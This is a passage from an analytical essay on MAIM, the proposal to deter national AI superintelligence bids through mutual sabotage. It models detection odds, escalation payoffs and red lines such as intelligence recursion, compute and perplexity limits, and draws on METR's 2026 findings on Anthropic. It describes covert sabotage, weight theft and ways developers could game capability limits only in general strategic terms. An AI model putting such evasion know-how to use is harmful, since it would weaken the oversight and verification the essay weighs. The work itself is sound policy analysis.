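MAIM's authors place the world above the band. *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that a state seeking an AI monopoly "must assume" that competitors will maim its project before it is nearly complete. That amounts to putting $s$ close to 1, which is a lot to ask, because sabotage has to succeed twice over. The rival must detect the bid in time, with probability $d$, and its attack must then work, with probability $k$. So

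$s = d \times k$.

If $d$ is 0.7 and $k$ is 0.6, then $s$ is only 0.42, well inside the band. Both figures are guesses. A state might hide a bid among ordinary data centers, or keep copies of its work that survive an attack. But even two fairly good chances multiply to a mediocre one, and reaching 97% would take nearly 99% for each. (A rival that has already detected a bid no longer needs to worry about $d$. It compares $k$ with $e/L$, and 0.6 is comfortably above 0.25, so it attacks.)

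*Superintelligence Strategy* expects a higher total because *any* alarmed rival could disable the project. Two independent saboteurs, each with a 42% chance of success, would stop a bid 66% of the time. But it would take seven to pass 97%, and their chances wouldn't really be independent, since a project hidden well enough to fool one intelligence agency would probably fool others.

A state whose bid is stopped may also try again. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists whether repeated sabotage is viable among its open research questions. The option to retry doesn't change the threshold for restraint, because a state that has lost $c$ and returned to its starting point faces the same choice as before. But it makes the band much less reassuring. A government that found the first bid worthwhile will find the second worthwhile too, and if each attempt has a 42% chance of being sabotaged,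 there is a 93% chance that at least one of three attempts will escape sabotage.

David Abecassis, who wrote the *Refining MAIM* essay for MIRI, has seen something like this in tabletop exercises, where people play governments in a crisis. He reports that in two such games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

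Abecassis calls this dynamic stable, and it is in the sense that neither side has a reason to change what it is doing. It may also be better than an undisturbed race. *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence differs from racing because it slows both sides down, and mutual sabotage can also slow them somewhat, even when it deters nobody. But one side still wins the slower race, and in the meantime both sides are getting used to attacking each other.

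### Is delay enough to deter?

Abecassis thinks MAIM fails mainly for other reasons, such as the difficulty of drawing a red line that anyone could monitor. But he also questions its potency, meaning whether the threatened loss is large enough to offset the gain from a bid. If superintelligence offers lasting dominance and safety from a rival's domination, he doubts that delay would deter a highly motivated government. Deterrence would then have to rely on punishment, through attacks on targets other than AI projects or through general hostilities. That would be more dangerous than deterrence by denial.

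The calculation supports his claim, at least for middling values of $s$. When sabotage works 42% of the time, the government with $W$ at 6 will hold back only if $c$ is at least 12.4. Its loss if the rival wins is only 8, so being stopped would have to be worse than losing the race. Even the calmer government, with $G$ at 1, would need a $c$ of about 1.4, which is more than the whole value of the status quo and more harm than wrecking a data center could do.

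A smaller punishment could deter if sabotage were also more reliable. With $c$ at 3, detection and attack success rates of 87% each would be just about enough. But a threat that raises $c$ will probably raise $e$ too, because the victim of a wider attack has more reason to retaliate. If $e$ rose to 6.5 along with $c$, the rival would attack only if sabotage had an 81% chance of working. If the chance were 78%, the threat would still deter anyone who believed it, but nobody should believe it because the rival would not attack.

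Abecassis concedes that leaders may be more cautious than a comparison of averages implies. A government might refuse to stake a huge investment on a bid that would probably fail, even if the prize made the gamble worthwhile on average. This is a fair point, but it applies less well to a government that expects a hidden rival to win, because restraint is then a gamble too. With $r$ at 0.5 and $L$ at 8, holding back is worth −3 on average, so a cautious leader may regard the bid as insurance. Abecassis adds that private companies do much of the work, so a government may see letting them continue as the default and any intervention as giving up its chance of winning.

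Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. If a rival is pursuing it at all costs, other states can still climb the escalation ladder to show how alarmed they are. If they reserve their worst threats for an intelligence recursion, the rival has a reason to choose a less dangerous method. This makes $G$ smaller, because a state that can still make good progress by cautious methods gains less from a reckless bid.

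This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow and steer a race, but a weaker defense of deterrence, because a state that continues by another route is still racing. Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that MAIM deters destabilizing projects, because they think no state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected such a strong response. They may be right, but a government can bid for dominance without accepting unlimited losses. With $G$ at 9 and $s$ at 0.42, it only has to accept losses below 12.4.

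### Does halting cost as much as sabotage?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that halting AI development would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its program either way. A government told to stop would therefore have little to lose by continuing and hoping that no attack comes.

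Their objection amounts to setting $c$ at zero in the calculation. The threshold $G/(G+c)$ then becomes 100%, whatever the size of the prize, so any chance of evading sabotage is worth taking. The objection is therefore broader than Abecassis's, which depends on the prize being enormous. Theirs would apply even to a state that wanted superintelligence only slightly.

Whether $c$ is zero depends on what the state has to give up. If it has to abandon frontier AI entirely, Rehman and colleagues are roughly right. Under MAIM, it is supposed to give up less. If the United States refrained from an intelligence recursion, it could keep its commercial models and the data centers that run them. It could lose some of those data centers if it tried a recursion and China attacked.

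With gentler sabotage, such as hackers quietly spoiling a training run, the developer loses some months and money but keeps its buildings, its chips and whatever its researchers learned before the run went wrong. A state that tried and failed might even end up better off than if it had held back, in which case $c$ is negative and no amount of such sabotage would deter it. So the objection is strongest against the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder, which are also the most believable threats.

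Hendrycks and Khoja answer this objection and Abecassis's together. Part of their answer is that a state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection, whether or not an attack ever comes, which leaves less money for research.

A cost that the bidder pays in any case is a good deterrent. Call it $h$. The threshold for restraint becomes

$s \ge (G - h)/(G + c)$.

With $G$ at 9 and $c$ at 0.25, an $h$ of 3 lowers the threshold from 97% to 65%. Adding the same 3 to the loss from failure would lower it only to 73%, because a state suffers that loss only when sabotage succeeds.

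But hardening also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. With these figures, a state that spends 1 on hardening its data centers comes out ahead if this reduces the chance of successful sabotage by more than 11 percentage points. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger for the near term. If strong security is as slow and uncompetitive as Hendrycks has said, $h$ is large for now and hardening adds little safety. Hardening will probably appeal more to a government that expects the race to last for years.

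### Sabotage as a punishment or a habit

Economists and others have built more careful models of the race, although few include sabotage. Four are especially relevant to MAIM: the RAND models by Root and by Abraham and colleagues, Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues. Their results differ on whether the threat of a worse disaster would restrain the two countries, largely because they make different assumptions about what happens when one country waits.

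| Model | Important assumption | Can states sabotage? | Does a worse disaster favor restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Cooperation brings the most growth, but sabotage pays individually | Yes | It could, if dangers accumulate |
| Abraham and colleagues | Both countries see the same risks and rewards | No | Yes, once it outweighs the advantage of racing |
| Tan | If one country waits, the other deploys AGI anyway | No | No |
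| Roussel and colleagues | A country that pauses and still wins does so safely | No | Yes |

Root's result, that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when the countries play once, is closer to a warning about MAIM than to support for it. "Dominant" means that each country does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, even if the other cooperates. MAIM needs sabotage to be a response to a bid. If China would sabotage American AI anyway, the United States gains no protection by holding back, and it loses as much through restraint as through a failed bid, though for a different reason from the one Rehman and colleagues describe.

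Root then adds three complications to the basic game: "wonder weapons" that arrive with AGI, repeated play, and preemptive strikes. Each makes competition and instability worse. This is unexpected for repeated play, which usually helps cooperation because players who will meet again can punish a cheat later and have a reason to protect the relationship.

Abraham and colleagues find that repeated interaction can help. In the repeated version of their model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does the countries collect ordinary returns on their AI investments. With the figures used earlier, a lone cheat's expected advantage of 16 exceeds the shared cost of 10 by 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, two countries that have each committed to a pace can still sustain patience, provided they earn at least 0.67 more per round that way than by cheating. If the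 chance is 50%, they must earn at least 6 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer.

The model doesn't include sabotage, but it could be added. In the example, a country that waits while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of being first. If it could sabotage the rival well enough to raise that to 40%, the rival's advantage from cheating would fall from 16 to 8, below the shared cost, and mutual waiting would become stable. Sabotage could achieve this without being close to certain to succeed, because the shared danger already offsets most of the advantage from cheating. If the gap between winning and losing were much larger, sabotage would have to be far more reliable.

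### Whether a worse disaster slows the race

Tan argues that in one kind of race, a worse possible disaster does not make states more careful. In this race, two countries are close to AGI, and the first to deploy it takes the whole prize if the system proves safe. If it does not, both countries suffer the same disaster. Safety research makes a safe system more likely over time, but deploying first means not waiting for that research.

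Say that deployment costs 1, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, the prize is 5 and the disaster would cost each country 10. A country that deploys can expect

$0.5 \times 5 - 0.5 \times 10 - 1 = -3.5$.

This is a terrible bargain, but waiting is worse if the rival deploys a system with the same chance of failure, because the country then gets none of the prize and can expect −5. So it deploys. If the disaster were ten times worse, deploying would be worth −48.5 and waiting −50, so deploying would still be better by 1.5. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision because the country faces it either way.

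With these figures, each country will deploy for any prize above 2, although a prize below 12 wouldn't justify the risk. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens it by raising the prize needed to justify the risk without changing the prize that triggers deployment. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies, which race in a large enough market even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

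Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so the damage from nuclear war is a reason only against striking, and a more destructive war is a better deterrent. A country that holds back in the AGI race has no such safety. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues more plainly that Washington and Beijing can both understand that the technology is unsafe and still fear the other getting it first even more.

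The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start one. MAIM challenges the assumption because a state that can sabotage its rival has an alternative to deploying first.

Mutual sabotage can easily be added to Tan's equations. If each country could stop the other's deployment 42% of the time, the risk of disaster would shrink equally whichever of them deployed, so it would still cancel out. But each country would waste its investment more often, so it would deploy only for a prize above about 3.4, up from 2. If sabotage worked 90% of the time, the prize would have to exceed 20. Sabotage therefore restrains these countries even though fear of disaster doesn't. But again, it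 has to be very reliable to restrain a country that expects an enormous prize.

A cost that falls only on the country that deploys also doesn't cancel out. Tan proposes a private liability, under which a developer would put up money in advance and forfeit it if it deployed without a safety certificate. In the example, an extra cost of 2 for the deploying country alone if deployment fails would raise the trigger from a prize of 2 to 4. MAIM's $c$ is this kind of cost, since it falls only on the state that makes a bid. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that targeted punishment can deter a state when shared danger can't.

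Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. If a country thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, it has an extra incentive to get there first. When Tan's model sets the loss from a disaster at 10, that incentive exactly offsets the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy for almost no prize. MAIM's supporters count on fear of an accident to make states willing to sabotage each other, but in Tan's model the same fear makes a state more eager to race if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Which response a state chooses presumably depends on whether sabotage looks easier than finishing first.

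Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because, in their model, one state's restraint makes disaster less likely. Each of two states chooses between pausing and racing. Pausing is slower, but a state that pauses and still wins does so safely. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The risk of disaster therefore no longer cancels out when a state compares pausing with racing.

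They measure the harm of losing control against the benefit of a safe win, which they set at 1. Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about who would win. The formulas then predict that both states will race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, but will race otherwise. Above 8.9, each will pause even if its rival doesn't.

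Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage over the loser is smaller. If the loser could keep 30% of the value of winning, the first threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. In all the other calculations too, a state is harder to hold back when the belief that the first to AGI wins is stronger.

These thresholds are low for anyone who takes human extinction seriously, since almost everyone would consider it more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. Such people would be unlikely to race, so the most likely explanation for a race is that leaders either don't accept the 15% or think that losing control would be much less bad than extinction. The formulas use the actual risk, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments act on the risk they perceive. They argue that perceptions are shifting toward caution, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the new government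 AI safety institutes. But much of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and it shows concern more clearly than willingness to stop.

An uneven race creates a problem that an even one does not. Suppose one state's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning if both choose the same pace, and losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader will pause whatever its rival does, because it would probably win anyway. Cutting corners is the laggard's only realistic chance, so it will race even if the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". Sabotage might be more useful here than anywhere else in their model, because only the laggard needs deterring, and it would have no reason to race if the leader could cancel the speed it gains by cutting corners.

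These models largely leave out how quickly one side can respond to the other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm that gets ahead eventually pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium. The model is about profits, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

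The threat of a return to racing keeps these firms patient, serving part of the purpose that sabotage serves in MAIM. The threat works less well if firms can hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh examine a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival can see it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break away.

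## Detecting a bid and defining the red line

Before a state can sabotage a rival's bid, it has to learn that the project exists, what the project's AI can do and how close it is to a real attempt at dominance. It also has to learn all this early enough to act. The calculation above combined these four requirements into one chance of detection, $d$, and used a guessed value of 0.7, which may be too high. Even if a state had a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, given that it had met the ones before, its chance of meeting all four would be about 66%. At present, learning that the project exists is much easier than meeting the other three.

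### Finding the project

Frontier AI depends on very large data centers, which are hard to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that satellites can easily spot undeclared ones, and that a Manhattan Project-style compound in the American desert would inevitably alarm China. Building a data center underground can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, so if a state tried to hide its project this way, its rival would have several extra years to detect the construction.

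A satellite can show that a building exists and roughly how much power and cooling it has, but not what the chips inside are doing. A state might also avoid building anything unusual. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that advances in distributed computing could let developers work in relative secrecy, since no single site would stand out.

In an August 2025 AI Frontiers essay on MAIM's observability problem, Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks even today's projects are too scattered to watch properly. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, and allied European countries have several more. China probably has the easier job, because security at Western laboratories is "shockingly lax", while Chinese laboratories work under a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. American analysts can learn a good deal about the many models that Chinese companies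 publish, but much less about any they keep to themselves. If Arnold is right, MAIM restrains Washington more than Beijing, because China is more likely to notice an American bid than the United States is to notice a Chinese one.

### Judging what it can do

Counting a rival's chips gives a rough idea of how capable its AI is. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports a correlation of over 95% between the compute, or computing work, that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. But Arnold points out that better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data could matter just as much as compute, and satellites can't be used to detect them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that took much less money and hardware to develop than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and the Trump administrations said it had surprised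 them.

A more recent American case shows how much compute estimates can miss. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to find out how fast the company was improving its models. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A foreign analyst who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would have missed the change.

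Public releases can show that the pace of AI progress has changed, but not always why. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still believe in a single jump followed by ordinary progress. The company's unreleased models make that belief hard to keep. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of tests on public models, warns readers not to treat it as a complete list of the most capable ones.

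Spies could fill some of these gaps. But METR's staff had better access than most spies would get, including internal test scores, figures on training compute and interviews with about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they still couldn't freely inspect Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. A Chinese analyst with the same files would presumably be no more certain.

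In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis gives two reasons for this kind of uncertainty. Developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding flaws in software, and a finished model can become much more capable with further training and better tools.

Spying to monitor a rival's progress is also, as Arnold observes, close to stealing the secrets needed to catch up. Anthropic seems to have had a similar worry about publication when it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". The documents most likely to settle a rival's doubts about a project may therefore be the ones that would most help the rival with its own project.

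### Intelligence recursion as a red line

Even a government with good information has to decide what it is looking for. A red line is the act or threshold that a state says or implies will trigger its response. The red line proposed for MAIM is an intelligence recursion. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks expects a recursion to be visible and open to sabotage.

This line is attractive because it targets the most dangerous kind of AI research and leaves most commercial AI alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes a recursion from today's use of AI to assist human researchers.

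Abecassis says a good red line must pass three tests: a state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, other states can monitor it, and they can communicate clearly where it is. He doubts that recursion passes. Waiting for fully automated research means reacting about as late as possible, since very little may then separate acceptable work, such as writing software without supervision, from a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Like Wildeford and Delaney, he also raises the problem of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems worth a conflict.

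Drawing the line a little earlier, at models that *could* do automated research, doesn't solve this. AI abilities tend to improve together, and a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research as well. A line that caught every such model would also catch ordinary commercial products. (Red lines drawn much earlier, at the supply of chips, are a different matter.)

### How gradual the crossing is

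METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5, which METR added to its record in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used much longer tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months, but the plot doesn't show when a model goes from being an assistant to being a researcher.

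AI models still lag in judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which research is worth doing may therefore be among the last things AI takes over, and it is much harder for an outsider to measure than coding.

The laboratories' own figures don't show when the red line is crossed either. Alphabet reports that AI generates half of Google's new code. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done if the code is as good and concise as before, though some colleagues disagree. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically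 accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

Such self-reports deserve caution. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk. Surveys with more modest results also show a gradual rise. In one by METR (2026), respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

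Anthropic's researchers said AI had made them about twelve times as fast, and Kwa calculated that it had made them at least twice as fast. The company's models were improving at double the old rate. But METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life", so there was no recursion by the strict definition.

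These figures are more compatible than they look. Cotra reasons that a model's capability depends on both training compute and the quality of the algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power hasn't grown any faster, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones more quickly, which raises the estimate to about ten times. This rough calculation shows how a large speedup in researchers' work could produce only a moderate speedup in overall progress.

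It also suggests recursion fails the first of Abecassis's tests. A state could presumably push the overall speedup to three or four times while a few people still approved every major experiment. The research wouldn't be fully autonomous, but the state would have much of the advantage the red line is supposed to prevent. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic in May, saying the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

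### A threshold with a number

A numerical threshold might be clearer. Anthropic has one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about dangerous capabilities. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an unpublished version was less certain. In that version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section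 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had.

The measurements couldn't show for certain whether the company had crossed the threshold it had chosen itself. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. This uncertainty remained even though the company had invited the evaluators. A foreign government deciding whether to attack would have less evidence.

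A full recursion might be easier to recognize, since AI systems would largely replace human researchers and use a great deal of computing power. But those signs are visible mainly from inside the company. From above, a data center running AI systems that do research could look much like one that serves customers.

### How much time a rival would have

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival would have plenty of time to respond, because in most projections a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis notes that others think a recursion could happen too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond, and Arnold worries about the extreme case of "minutes, hours, or days".

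The evidence from 2026 fits the slower view better, at least for the lead-up to a recursion, since Anthropic's acceleration has unfolded over about a year. But Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within another year.

A state may be able to sabotage a rival's project within months but need longer to establish that it should. METR took eleven weeks to study one cooperating company. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a tenfold speedup as a fairly modest outcome of a recursion, and at that rate eleven weeks would contain more than two years of ordinary progress. A state that relies on this red line would therefore need to watch closely and have its attack ready well before anyone crosses it.

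### False alarms

A state with poor information can miss a real bid, as American intelligence might if a Chinese company quietly adopted a powerful new architecture. It can also see a bid where there is none. In Arnold's example, the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a drive for superintelligence, when China is really setting up a national cloud computing service.

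False alarms may be common because harmless projects greatly outnumber bids. Suppose China is watching twenty large American projects, one of which is a bid. Its analysts recognize a real bid 90% of the time and mistake a harmless project for one 10% of the time. On average, they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so each alarm has about a 32% chance of being right.

Whether China attacks depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is right. Using the earlier symbols, where $k$ is the chance that an attack works, $L$ the harm if the rival wins and $e$ the expected harm from escalation, China attacks only if

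$pkL > e$.

With $k$ at 0.6, $L$ at 8 and $e$ at 2, China needs to be at least 42% sure that a project is a bid before attacking, so it lets the alarm pass. If its analysts improve and mistake only 5% of harmless projects for bids, an alarm has a 49% chance of being right. China now attacks because its intelligence is better, even though the target is still slightly more likely to be harmless.

Winner-take-all belief lowers the standard of proof. A calmer government, with $L$ at 4, would need to be 83% sure before it attacked. One that thinks losing would be twice as bad will act when it is only half as sure. Apart from the crises that mistaken attacks could cause, they also weaken deterrence, because a state gains less from restraint if its rival may attack it anyway. Call the chance of such a mistaken attack $f$, and suppose that it does the same harm, $c$, as sabotage of a real bid. Restraint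 then pays only if

$(s - f)c \ge (1 - s)G$,

where $s$ is again the chance that sabotage stops a bid and $G$ is what a successful bid would gain. With $G$ at 9 and $c$ at 3, a 20% chance of a mistaken attack raises the required $s$ from 75% to 80%. If a rival hits harmless projects as often as real bids, the left side is zero, and the threat deters nobody unless sabotage is certain to work. A rival has to be able to tell a bid from ordinary AI development, as well as being willing to attack.

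Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they see this as a danger of any race to superintelligence rather than a flaw in MAIM. They are right that states would spy on each other and misjudge what they saw even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But poor visibility matters more for MAIM than for most policies, because MAIM is supposed to make the race safer and can do so only if states usually judge correctly.

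### The transparency circle

More transparency would reduce both kinds of mistake, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand it. Abecassis thinks this argument is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a red line it can't monitor. If the state needs inspections to monitor the line, it can't use the threat to get them.

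The one solution he sees is to threaten other targets. China might say it would attack ordinary data centers, or targets unrelated to AI, unless the United States admitted inspectors. This seems unprecedented to him. States have good reason to resist such blackmail, and the information it produced would need very careful checking before anyone could trust it.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe a more gradual way out. States begin with a rough threat based on the espionage and sabotage they can already carry out. That threat persuades each side to reveal a little more, and with better information they can draw more precise red lines. This could work if the first threat is good enough to start the process, but that is less clear after the events at Anthropic. Outsiders could tell in 2026 that progress was fast, but only insiders could tell whether it had doubled and how much of that was due to AI.

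A state could also make a rival's refusal to be transparent the trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival fortifies its projects and rejects every request for transparency, other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. Refusal is easier to observe than a recursion, but it can be innocent. Anthropic invited METR in and still withheld most of the best evidence to protect its commercial position, and a company would have even more reason to withhold it from inspectors who worked for China.

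### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threat. People also obey laws that use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and say that a threat to attack anyone who reached "AGI" would be useless. They want governments to begin with a somewhat ambiguous line and keep clarifying it through talks. If talks fail, a first mild act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

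Ambiguity can make a cautious government stay well back, but the conduct in both examples is easier to detect or judge than a recursion. A government that shuts down another country's power grid knows that it has done so, and the victim will notice the outage. Courts decide whether conduct was reasonable after the event, when they have heard the evidence, whereas a rival has to judge a suspected recursion before it finishes. American policy on Taiwan, which Abecassis uses to explain deterrence, is similar to the power-grid case. The United States is deliberately unclear about what it would do if China attacked the island, but everyone would know that an attack had begun.

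Uncertainty about how a rival will respond can deter a government from crossing a red line, as long as both sides can recognize a crossing. When they can't agree on whether one has happened, each will tend to interpret the line in its own favor. If both believe the first to AGI wins, a government has a strong reason to move as close to the line as it dares and to believe it hasn't crossed, while its rival has a strong reason to believe it has. Mild sabotage meant as a warning doesn't entirely solve this problem, because the most covert kinds work partly by looking like technical faults, and a government that mistakes sabotage for a fault won't notice the warning.

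### Training compute as a threshold

A limit on training compute would be easier to define than a recursion, because governments could forbid any training run above a certain number of calculations. Chips are physical objects made by few companies, and the number of calculations is at least related to how capable the finished model is.

But training compute is only loosely related to AI progress, and the evidence of 2026 suggests that the relationship is loosest when AI speeds up AI research, which is what MAIM most depends on detecting. If Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, a limit on compute could leave this kind of acceleration unaffected for a long time. A recursion also uses models that are already trained, so a state could keep each training run below the limit and still use an enormous number of chips to run artificial researchers.

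A foreign government could check part of this. Analysts could estimate the most computing a data center could do in a month from its size and power supply, and rule out sites too small for a forbidden training run. For larger sites, they would have to know how the operator divided its chips between training, research and customers. Even METR didn't learn how Anthropic split its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. It had planned to check, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, according to Bot Mutiny.

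### A limit on perplexity

Governments or companies could instead limit capability directly, and let a developer exceed the limit only after it shows that its safeguards are adequate. Perplexity is one possible measure of capability.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If $p_i$ is the probability that it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over $N$ pieces

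$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$.

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below without showing their safeguards.

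Perplexity has some appeal as a red line because it is a single number that falls smoothly as models improve at prediction, and anyone who has the model can measure it. Unlike a limit on compute, it would also reflect better algorithms to the extent that they improved prediction.

But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. A limit on perplexity would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make the model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could keep improving its model after reaching the limit.

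This loophole is especially serious for MAIM. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes, and coding is one of the abilities that an automated researcher most needs. A perplexity limit might therefore slow general improvement in models while leaving open a fairly direct path to a recursion. Developers might also game the limit, for instance by training a model to be slightly worse at predicting the kind of text in the test while leaving its other abilities intact.

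Companies that agreed on such a limit could at least show their results to one another or to an evaluator they all trusted. A foreign government would find perplexity harder to check than compute, because perplexity leaves no trace that a satellite could see. Each government could test the other country's models if their weights were public, but not models that companies used only internally. The two governments would also need to agree on a test text that no model had seen, and on a common unit, since models divide text into pieces differently.

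A spy who stole a model's weights could get around most of this and measure its perplexity exactly, but the spy's government would then have the model. Without the weights, that government would have to rely on the developer's word or on inspectors inside the laboratory, and the inspectors would still need a way to know that they were testing the developer's best model.

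## How much delay sabotage can cause

The calculation above used a single probability, $k$, that an attack works once a state has found a rival's bid. But an attack is more likely to delay an AI project than to end it, so whether it works depends on how much time the attacker needs. Delaney counts a six-month delay as success. That would let a rival six months behind catch up, and Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about that far behind between 2022 and 2025. A rival two years behind would need a two-year delay. A government that wants nobody to build superintelligence would have to keep attacking indefinitely.

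### Stealing or spoiling a model

*Superintelligence Strategy* puts the theft of weights on the covert-sabotage rung of its sample escalation ladder, but theft mainly speeds up the thief and takes nothing away from the model's owner. A leader with more chips can pull ahead again even when both sides have the same model, so the thief has to keep stealing. Delaney notes that if China could keep doing so deep into an intelligence recursion, the United States might never get a decisive lead, and China would have no need to attack. Theft doesn't help a government that mainly fears loss of control, because it leaves two states with the dangerous system.

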